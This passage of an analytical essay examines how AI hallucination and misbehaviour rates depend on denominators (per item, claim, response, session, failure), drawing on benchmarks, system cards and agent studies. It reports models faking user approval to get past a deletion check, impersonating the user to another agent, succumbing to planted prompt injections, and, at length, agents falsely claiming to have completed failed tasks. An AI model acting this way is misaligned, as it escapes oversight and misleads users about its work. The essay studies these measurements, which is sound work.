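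That tendency matters when users ask about things no model could know. Another commenter on Hacker News gave the example of events after a model's training data ends. Knowing earlier facts doesn't help with such questions, and the only good response from memory is to abstain. For users who mostly ask questions like these, the rate per failure predicts the error rate better than the rate per item does.

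Abstaining also matters for models with search tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have less factual knowledge but abstain more readily, may suit systems that send hard questions to an outside source.

The main argument against this denominator is that a more knowledgeable model is tested on fewer and harder questions. Opus 4.8's hallucination rate is based on about 3,200 questions, and GLM-5.2's on about 4,500. A Hacker News commenter suggested that a model may detect gaps in its knowledge more easily when the questions are easier. If so, a model that misses only the hardest questions will appear to make up answers habitually.

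An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a test contains 40 obviously obscure questions and 20 trick questions whose wrong answers look right. When a model can't answer correctly, it guesses wrongly on 10% of the obscure questions and 80% of the trick questions, and abstains on the rest. A weak model can't answer any of the 60 questions, so it gives 4 + 16 = 20 wrong answers, a hallucination rate of 20 ÷ 60 = 33%. A strong model can answer all the obscure questions but none of the trick questions, so it gives 16 wrong answers to the 20 questions it can't answer, a hallucination rate of 16 ÷ 20 = 80%. The strong model has the higher rate even though it gives fewer wrong answers and guesses no more often than the weak model on the trick questions.

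It is unknown how much of the real gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 comes from this effect. Finding out would require comparing them on the questions that both failed.

A second problem is that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Fable 5.1 gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and abstains on 100. If it learned the answers to those 100 questions and nothing else changed, it would have 780 right answers and the same 220 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer.

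This can affect an overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Before learning the 100 answers, the model in the example scores 10 × 0.68 + 5 × 0.31 = 8.4 of the 15 available points. Afterwards it scores 10 × 0.78 + 5 × 0 = 7.8, a loss of 0.6 points, even though it has become strictly better at the test.

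The example shows that a rising hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model has become more willing to guess. In real training, a model that learns new facts usually also corrects some of its wrong answers, and if it corrects wrong answers and fills gaps in the same proportion, its hallucination rate stays the same.

A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first on this measure with a rate of 1%, while Claude Fable 5 led on both accuracy (65%) and net score (43). DeepLearning.AI, an education company, had earlier noted in *Behold Mythos!* (2026) that Fable 5 ranked 15th on hallucinations while leading on the other two measures. A model that abstained on every question would have a perfect score of 0% on both hallucination rate and error rate per item.

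The rate per failure is therefore useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, because their denominators are about the same size and probably contain similar questions. When accuracy differs as much as it does between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the rate is a poor guide to which model will mislead a user more often.

### Choosing a penalty instead

A net score avoids dividing by failures or attempts. Its denominator is always the full set of questions, and it subtracts something for each wrong answer. But the evaluator then has to decide how much to subtract. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points, then:

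score = percentage correct − k × percentage incorrect

With k = 0, this is accuracy. AA-Omniscience uses k = 1. As k grows, right answers matter less, and the ranking approaches the ranking by errors per item.

The choice of penalty, k, can change which model scores highest. With k = 1, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. With k = 0.5, Fable 5.1 gets 68 − 11 = 57 and Carbon gets about 56, but the figures are rounded, so the gap is too small to show which is ahead. With a smaller k, Fable 5.1 is ahead. Gemini 4 Argon could overtake Carbon only with a penalty of about 4 or more, because it answers far fewer questions correctly.

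A half-point penalty for wrong answers is a realistic alternative. Jackson and colleagues mention it as a possible change because a one-point penalty favors models that abstain. In their 2025 results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. With a half-point penalty, a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 instead of 0, while a model that always abstained would still score 0.

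Some comparisons don't depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Opus 4.8 had more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GLM-5.2, so it scores higher with any penalty, including none. This is a good reason to prefer it for answering factual questions from memory, despite its higher hallucination rate. But o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty is less than about 0.04 points per wrong answer. Readers who can see the percentages of right and wrong answers can check whether a ranking depends on the penalty without choosing one first.

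Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, gives results for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

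If the net score hardly moved, the additional right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out. In effect, Mythos 5.1 answered more questions and was right about half the time on the extra ones. Its accuracy went up, and so did all three of its error rates. It looks better than Mythos 5 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about one point.

Anthropic's 0.57 equals 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, while Artificial Analysis reported 46 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic published its figure on 1 September, before version 1.1 removed the easy questions. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards that can hand a question to another model. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't show that either evaluator made a mistake.

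A penalty also tells a model when it should answer. If the model's chance of being right is P, answering earns P − k × (1 − P) points on average, which is more than the zero points for abstaining only if:

P > k ÷ (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, criticizes ordinary grading for encouraging models and their developers to attempt every question. The first row shows why this happens, since a wrong answer loses no points and even a wild guess might raise the score.

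The F-score that OpenAI's researchers also used to score SimpleQA implicitly penalizes wrong answers. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct, which equals 2 × correct answers ÷ (questions + attempts). A guess with probability P of being right adds an average of 2P to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if P is more than half the current F-score. Models that know less are therefore penalized less for guessing. At an F-score of 40%, a model gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, which is the threshold if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. At an F-score of 80%, the threshold is 40% and the implied penalty is two-thirds of a point.

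### Stating the rule in the question

AA-Omniscience's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so they don't settle whether a model that is 40% sure of an answer should give it. Answering will probably lose points under the actual scoring rule, but would be the right choice if the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point. A poor net score can therefore result from misjudging how likely an answer is to be correct, or from a reasonable assumption about the penalty that differs from the actual rule.

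Kalai and colleagues, whose paper on hallucinations appeared in *Nature* in 2026, propose to fix this by stating the scoring rule in the question. An example in their 2025 preprint tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. This rearranges the formula above, so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 90% gives 9. A model that is 70% sure should answer when the penalty is 1, because it would gain 0.4 points on average, and abstain when the penalty is 3, because it would lose 0.2.

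Human exams have long had similar rules. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. Candidates knew the rule before they started.

Stating the rule lets an evaluator put the same questions to a model several times with different penalties. A model that judges its own knowledge well should abstain more as the penalty rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. If its answers stay the same when the penalty goes from 1 to 9, either it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones or it is ignoring the instruction. A single run of AA-Omniscience can't reveal this, because it records only one balance between answering and abstaining. (A curve of errors against the share of questions answered would show others.)

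The preprint argues for adding such rules to the tests that developers already compete on, not just to special hallucination tests. If most leaderboards still reward guessing, one that doesn't will have little influence on how developers train their models. This seems right about incentives, but developers could train a model to adjust to a stated penalty in a test without changing what it does in ordinary conversation, where users almost never state one.

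Evaluators would still have to choose which penalties to use, and readers would have to decide which one fits their situation. A penalty of 9 might suit a pharmacist checking a dose, because a wrong answer could be far worse than none. A penalty close to zero would be more sensible for someone trying to remember the name of a film, since a wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds. If the models' results on this test carried over to such questions, Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for the film and either Gemini model for the dose.

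## Does it matter whether errors are counted per claim, per response or per session?

A short factual question gives a model one chance to be wrong, but most of what people ask a chatbot gets a longer answer with several factual claims, any of which could be false. An evaluator can report the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, and the two can rank models differently. The share of responses is also a rate per item, since each item gets one response.

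Suppose a response makes n claims and each is wrong with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In an invented example, Model E writes short answers with 3 claims each and gets 5% of its claims wrong. Model F writes long answers with 12 claims each and gets 2% wrong.

| Invented figures for 100 responses | Model E | Model F | Which looks better |
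|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims ÷ all claims | 15 ÷ 300 = 5% | 24 ÷ 1,200 = 2% | F |
| Responses with at least one error | 14% | 22% | E |

F is better for someone who wants a single fact from the answer. Someone who forwards whole answers to a client without checking them will send out fewer faulty ones with E, but only because E's answers contain fewer claims. Getting 12 claims from E would take four responses, and the chance of at least one error in those four is 46%, more than twice F's. A model can lower its error rate per response by writing less, much as it can lower its errors per item by abstaining. It can also lower its error rate per claim by adding obviously true statements.

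### When errors cluster

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. Hard topics also produce more errors than easy ones. A second equation holds however the errors are distributed:

share of responses with an error = average errors per response ÷ average errors in a faulty response

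F averages 0.24 errors per response. If each faulty response contains one error, 24% of F's responses are faulty. If each contains three, only 8% are, and F looks better than E on both measures. The error rate per claim and the length of the answers therefore set an upper limit on the share of responses that are faulty, but they don't determine it.

Errors can cluster strongly, as some of Anthropic's security tests show. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, to try to make the agent follow them. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Without the extra software that screens for such attacks, 70 attempts (2.5%) succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 100 (3.6%) against Claude Opus 5, which had its reasoning turned off. If the successes had been independent, nearly every scenario would have had at least one, but only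 6 of the 14 did for Fable 5 and only 4 for Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore did worse than Fable 5 per attempt but better per scenario, though with so few scenarios a difference of two could easily be chance.

### OpenAI's paired rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of rate for the same answers. OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

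| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, swap ranks. o3 was slightly more accurate per claim, but more of its responses contained a major error, probably because it made more claims per response. Dividing the correct claims in the last column by the share of claims that were correct gives about 8.8 claims per response for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o, so o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response and GPT-4o about 1.0. The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but the mechanism is the same as with E and F.

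If errors were independent, the formula would predict at least one error in about 70% of o3's responses and 66% of GPT-4o's. The published rates per response are less than a third of those figures. Clustering probably explains part of the difference. The rest arises because OpenAI counts both minor and major errors in the rate per claim but only major ones in the rate per response. The two effects can't be separated using the published figures.

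The rate per claim also depends on how the grader divides a response into claims. If one of a response's ten claims is wrong, the rate is 10%. If a different grader splits each of the nine correct claims in two, there are 19 claims and the rate falls to about 5%, but the rate per response doesn't change. When humans checked the GPT-5 grader's work, they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. Still, disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the models' error rates are between 4.5% and 12.9%, unless the humans checked a sample with unusually many doubtful claims.

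### The same model in two system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines the two rates in much the same way and plots them in charts. The technology site Aigazine reported the values as follows:

| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

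Both columns rank the models in the same order, but from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 the error rate fell by 47% per claim and only 34% per response. OpenAI's launch post had a slightly different figure for GPT-5.2. It put the share of responses with an error at 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2, a fall of 30%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The card describes GPT-5.2 only as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

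In the launch post, OpenAI explained that rates per claim are far lower than rates per response because most responses contain many claims. As a rough check, the share of faulty responses can't be larger than the average number of errors per response, so GPT-5 Thinking must have averaged at least about 6.6 claims per response (7.3 ÷ 1.1). The true number is higher if some responses contained several errors or if some errors were minor.

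GPT-5 Thinking appears in both cards. Its error rates were 4.5% per claim and 4.8% per response in August 2025, and 1.1% and 7.3% in December. A change in the model's accuracy alone would hardly cut the first rate by three-quarters and raise the second by half, so the prompts, the grader, the length of the answers or the way of splitting them into claims must have changed too. The December card, which tested both models together, shows GPT-5.2 making fewer mistakes than GPT-5, at 5.8% per response against 7.3%. Anyone who compared that 5.8% with GPT-5's 4.8% from the August card would conclude that the newer model makes more.

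The term "hallucination rate" can leave the unit unclear. The GPT-5.2 card also reports a "hallucination rate" below 1% in each of five areas, including law and finance, when the model can browse the web. Given the other figures, this is almost certainly a rate per claim. A lawyer who read it as the share of answers containing a mistake could be far too optimistic.

### What later cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a much larger improvement per claim than per response. In tests on conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

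The 23% is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, so at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (81% × 1.23 ≈ 100%). OpenAI may instead have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be wrong. In that case, if errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would need to make about a quarter more claims per response to cancel out nearly all of the improvement.

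In the same card, OpenAI corrects for length on its health test, HealthBench. Longer answers tend to score higher because the test awards points for useful content, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It describes no such correction for factual errors, where longer answers are at a disadvantage.

By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting the error rate per claim. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the error a user had flagged. It again uses flagged conversations, which biases the comparison against the older models whose mistakes users flagged. Some of those mistakes will have been due to chance, so even an equally accurate new model would be expected to repeat only some of them. Without a rate per claim or the number of claims per response, readers can't tell how much of an improvement per response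 comes from greater accuracy and how much from shorter answers.

Astra's headline figure also changed after publication. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. On the afternoon of 3 September, the post listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra's rate was lower each time, but the ratio between the two rose from about three to nearly five before returning to about three.

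An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. Whether noise could explain this change depends on the number of test items, which the system card doesn't give, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out. With 500 items, 4.2% is 21 errors and 2% is 10, and a second run could differ by that much by chance, though not often. With 5,000 items, the counts would be 210 and 100, and chance could not explain the difference, so the evaluation itself would have to have changed.

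### Why Vectara publishes an answer rate

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that counts errors per summary. Each model has to summarise the same articles, more than 7,700 in the current version, using only what they contain. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated.

The instructions tell the model to decline if the text is unreadable or doesn't contain enough to summarise. A refusal contains no summary to check, so Vectara divides by the number of summaries the model completed, which makes this a rate per attempt. If it divided by the number of articles, every refusal would count as a faithful summary.

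Dividing by completed summaries rewards a model for skipping difficult articles, just as model C gained by skipping hard questions. About half of Vectara's articles are complex, and models hallucinate more on those. Suppose a model hallucinates on 4% of the simple articles and 16% of the complex ones, or 10% overall. If it refuses half of the complex ones, its rate falls to 8% although its summaries are no better. Vectara gives this risk as the reason for publishing the answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised, alongside the hallucination rate. In this example, the answer rate would fall to 75%, so readers could see that the model had skipped articles.

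Vectara's chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. This limit leaves little to gain from indiscriminate refusing. If the model in the example refused 5% of all articles, chosen at random from the complex ones, its error rate would only fall from 10% to 9.7%. But a model that could identify articles it was about to get wrong, and refused those, could lower its error rate to 5.3% and still qualify. Perhaps the leaderboard should reward this, since it would be a useful skill.

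Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries. The detector labels each summary once, however long it is, so a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail. If two models have the same hallucination rate but one writes summaries twice as long, that model probably makes fewer errors per claim.

### From completions to sessions

Once people are using a model, the units for counting errors can get both smaller and larger. A completion is normally a single output from the model, and an agent working on a long task may produce hundreds in one session as it reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results.

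Anthropic monitors how its own staff and test systems use its models, and reports that Claude Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In another, it told a second agent that it was the user, and falsely claimed that the user had written review comments. The rate was below 0.001% for some rarer behaviours, such as trying to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off.

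Even at a rate of one completion in 10,000, the chance of at least one case grows with the number of completions, following the same formula as for errors. The table uses a rate of 0.01%, which Anthropic gives only as an upper limit. The last column uses the second equation and assumes that an affected session contains ten cases, as might happen if an agent keeps trying to get past the same obstacle.

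| Completions per session | Sessions affected if cases are independent | Sessions affected if there are ten cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The same rate per completion could mean that one session in 5,000 is affected, or almost one in ten. Rates per day also depend on usage. If cases were independent, someone who runs five sessions of 200 completions a day would have a 9.5% chance of at least one case on any given day and an 86% chance over 20 working days. A company that runs 5,000 such sessions a day would produce a million completions and about 100 cases, which could be spread over 99 sessions or concentrated in ten.

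Anthropic's system card doesn't say how many completions the company monitored or how many a typical session contained, so readers can't make the conversion for its actual traffic. The reported rate of "fewer than 0.01%" covers only what the automated monitor caught, but it may also be far below 0.01%.

Comparisons between organisations' error rates are unreliable when the tasks or counting methods differ. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff by having the model redo the last turn of each, including any tool use. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two rates are comparable because both models got the same tasks and OpenAI counted flagged turns in the same way.

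Astra's 0.063% is a share of turns, while Anthropic's 0.01% for Fable 5.1 is an upper limit on the share of completions, and one of OpenAI's turns can contain many completions. Compared without adjustment, the figures make Fable 5.1 look at least six times better. If a turn took 20 completions, however, Anthropic's limit would correspond to as much as 0.2% of turns, about three times Astra's rate. The apparent order could change once a turn contained more than about six completions. Converting the units would still leave differences in the two companies' monitors, tasks and definitions of an incident.

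Other published rates use other units. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, before its other safeguards took effect. That is close to Astra's 0.063%, but it measures a different behaviour, and the turns are mostly chat rather than long stretches of coding. Transluce, a research lab, reports rates per session, which can't be compared with Anthropic's figure without knowing how many completions a session contains and how the cases cluster. Readers wouldn't have to guess if an organisation published the number of affected sessions along with its total sessions and completions.

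## How often do agents that fail a task say that they succeeded?

A session can contain many completions, but the user often reads only the last one, in which the agent reports what it has done. Advani found that agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed sessions. The failures came from a set of 9,876 sessions by eight models on the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, which tests how agents handle simulated customer-service requests. The false successes are 36% of failures but only 6% of all sessions.

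Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by searching for set phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Another 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani kept these ambiguous cases in the denominator but not in the numerator. Leaving them out would raise the rate per failure from 36% to 45%. Counting them all as false successes would raise it to 56%, but would raise the rate per run only from 6% to 10%.

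A phrase search also doesn't identify which part of a task a message is about. Suppose an agent is asked to cancel two bookings, cancels only the first, and truthfully writes that the first "has been cancelled". The agent has failed the task, so this method labels the run a false success.

### Airline, retail and telecom

The runs cover three kinds of business. Advani gives the number of failures in each and the percentage that were false successes, from which the other rates follow:

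| | Runs | Failures | False successes | Per failure | Per run | Per success claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 9.8% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 10.5% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

(The last column assumes that agents reported every completed task as a success.)

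The three rates rank the domains in the same order, but the overall figures don't describe any of the domains well. Without telecom, 47% of failures and 10% of runs would be false successes. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, and Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. With only one such domain and 15 cases, some other difference between the tasks could also explain the lower rates.

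The rate per failure ranges across models from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Ranking by false successes per run would almost certainly keep these two in the same order, since GPT-5.2 would have to fail six times as often as Qwen to change it. The order is less certain in the middle, where the two Claude models misreported roughly 30–35% of their failures and the Gemini models and GLM-5 roughly 40–50%. A model at 35% has more false successes per run than one at 40% if it fails just 15% more often. The rate per failure also depends on the mix of domains, because a model that failed mostly in telecom would get a low rate even if it behaved like the others in every domain.

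Advani also tested whether software could detect false successes from the record of a run. None of five language models scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A simple text classifier did better. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common false successes are. If the classifier worked equally well on telecom runs alone, where 0.4% of success claims are false, about one flag in 20 would be correct.

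### What the AppWorld figure leaves out

In Advani's other test, AppWorld, agents reported success in 75.8% of their failures, a much higher rate. These agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, use simulated personal apps for things like email, payments and music. An agent that finishes writes "success" or "fail" into a status field, so no one has to interpret its wording.

The 75.8% covers only failed runs with a status, and only two of the four agent designs. Advani's counts for those two designs account for all 3,510 of their runs:

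| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Status "success", task completed | 589 |
| Status "success", task failed | 1,425 |
| Status "fail" | 454 |
| No status | 1,042 |

The 1,425 false successes are 75.8% of the 1,879 failures with a status. The rate drops to 49% if runs without a status also count as failures. False successes make up 41% of all runs and 71% of success claims.

Advani excludes the runs without a status because the agent stopped partway and never claimed to have finished. This is defensible if an agent that stops partway has had no chance to misreport, in which case the 75.8% is the rate of misreporting among runs where the agent had the chance. For someone who wants to know what happens when these agents fail, the 49% is the better figure because it includes the runs where the agent stopped without reporting a status.

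The two excluded agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so Advani reasonably calls their status field uninformative. But an agent that can't report failure is the worst kind for a user, and including these designs would raise the 75.8% figure.

The exclusions can also affect which model looks better. Among failed runs in which the model reported a status, DeepSeekCoder claimed success in 89% and LLaMA-3 in 67%. DeepSeekCoder had 210 such runs and LLaMA-3 had 325, so they falsely claimed success about 187 and 218 times. If both models attempted the same number of tasks, LLaMA-3 made more false claims per run. DeepSeekCoder may have had fewer of these failures because it completed more tasks, or because it more often stopped without reporting a status.

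Agents misreported 88% of their failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76% at the middle one and 70% at the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents averaged 23 calls to the apps when they falsely claimed success and 37 when they honestly reported failure, which suggests that those who claimed success had given up early.

This matters for comparing models because a stronger model's failures are mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a weak model fails 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, while a strong one fails 10, 30 and 100. If both misreport at the AppWorld rate for each level, the weak model misreports 78% of its failures and the strong one 73%. The strong model looks more honest, although both misreport at the same rate at each level. In the earlier example with trick questions, the same kind of selection made the strong model look worse, so researchers have to measure the direction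 of the effect for each test.

### Browser agents that declare themselves finished

Newer models also differ in how often they finish at all. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 519 tasks across seven websites and ran each task once normally and once with an obstacle. The obstacles include decoy records, temporary errors and "Saved" messages that appear when the server has saved nothing. The researchers then checked the data on the server. A competent person can get around the obstacles, and human participants completed 66% of a sample of the altered tasks on their first attempt.

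For the altered tasks, the researchers report how many runs each agent completed and what share of the runs it declared finished had failed. Multiplying that share by the share of all runs declared finished gives the rate of false success claims per run. Dividing this rate by the agent's failure rate gives the rate per failed run.

| Altered tasks | Completed | Declared finished | Wrongly, per declaration | Wrongly, per run | Wrongly, per failure |
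|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 99–100% | 54% | about 54% | nearly all |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 99–100% | 57% | about 57% | nearly all |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 99–100% | 65% | about 65% | nearly all |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 99–100% | 85% | about 85% | nearly all |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | about 65% | 55% | about 36% | about 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | about 65% | 58% | about 38% | about 52% |

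When Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declare a task finished, they are wrong at nearly the same rate, so a user who sees "finished" has equally little reason to trust either. But Opus 4.7 made a false declaration in a third fewer runs than Gemini. The rates per declaration are nearly equal because Gemini also completed more tasks, and so made more true declarations.

In many of the runs where the Claude models didn't falsely claim success, they repeated the same action or stopped without declaring anything, so their lower rates per run and per failure aren't evidence that they admitted their failures. Those outcomes are still better for the user than a false "finished", because it's obvious that something went wrong.

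An agent can look better on these measures by being worse at the job. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 13% of the altered tasks when it worked from screenshots instead of the page's text. It seldom declared a task finished, so it did so wrongly in only about a quarter of runs, less than half the rate of the text version. But 66% of its declarations were wrong, compared with 54% for the text version.

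These rates are upper limits on how often agents falsely claim success, because an agent can end a run with the "finished" action while admitting that it failed. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" and "submitted", and found them in about three-quarters of the runs that an agent declared finished although a required change was missing. Even in those runs, the agent may have believed a forged message. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a false confirmation from the network and stopped. It was careless not to check the order, but it did not lie.

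### Tests in which every task fails

One way to measure reporting separately from ability is to make success impossible, as Zhu and colleagues did in 100 tasks with failed tools. The failure was visible to all six models, but with no special instructions they still claimed success in 22.8% of responses. The share of success claims that were false would be useless here, because it would be 100% for any model that claimed success at all.

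The 22.8% depends heavily on the wording of the requests. A fifth of the tasks use neutral wording. The rest are split equally among four kinds of pressure, in which the user is in a hurry, expects a particular answer, forces a choice, or wants the failure concealed. Among the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85% on the forced-choice tasks and close to zero on the neutral, hurried and expected-answer tasks. Their overall average was 28.5%, so the rate on the concealment tasks was at most about 57%.

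Agents would therefore have falsely claimed success in almost no responses if the test had used only neutral requests, and in most responses if it had used only forced choices. The average applies to users whose requests follow the same mix, but few people ask an agent to hide its failures one time in five. The scenarios also differ between conditions, so the wording of the requests may not explain the whole gap.

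Instructions to the models also changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest false-success rate of the six models, 34%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 had 26.5%. With instructions not to make unsupported claims and to disclose what had gone wrong, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell to 3%, while Nemotron's fell only to 20.5%. Requiring every response to state its status, evidence, limitations and next step reduced the average rate across all six models to 0.8%.

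Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, had the lowest misreporting rate, 6%. But it would also fail far more often in real work. If it failed 60% of its tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 10%, and their misreporting rates stayed the same, false successes would make up 3.6% of Llama's tasks and 3.4% of Sonnet's.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, also gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete as asked, but without encouraging them to lie. The 200 tasks are of five types. In three, the agent has to read a file, but its reading tool is broken, the file lacks the information the user wants, or the file is unreadable and a decoy with a similar name sits in the same folder. In the other two, the agent has to download a document and then do something else, but it has no download tool or the document doesn't exist. Another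 model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent disclosed the problem.

| Problem not disclosed | Broken tool | Useless file | Decoy used | No download tool | No such document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 55% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70% | 75% | 65% | 47.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 75% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Average of 11 models | 62.5% | 76% | 54% | 72% | 61% |

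These are all rates per failure, yet GPT-5's rate ranges from 0% to 75%. Llama 3.1 405B looks better than Claude 4 Sonnet if the five types count equally (54% against 63.5%), but much worse on the download tasks alone (89% against 54%). Counting only failures removes the effect of ability, but the test designer still decides which failures to include.

The rates are far higher than those Zhu and colleagues found for neutral requests. This may be partly because many of the tasks with a broken tool or useless file require an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the models' rates fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. This fits the high rate on forced choices in the other test. A format with no room for "I couldn't open the file" makes an honest answer difficult, and developers often impose such formats so that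 other software can read the output.

The study also reports how often agents invented an answer that depended on the missing document, apparently as a share of the tasks in which they didn't disclose the failed download. With no download tool, this rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. An invented answer counts only if the agent also didn't disclose the failure, and Gemini failed to disclose it in only 30% of these tasks, so its 100% represents at most 30% of the tasks. The published percentages also imply that the denominator differs between models, since 90.9% fits 10 cases out of 11 and 96% fits 24 out of 25. With undisclosed failures as the denominator, a model that usually discloses the problem can still score 100%.

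### Invented research results

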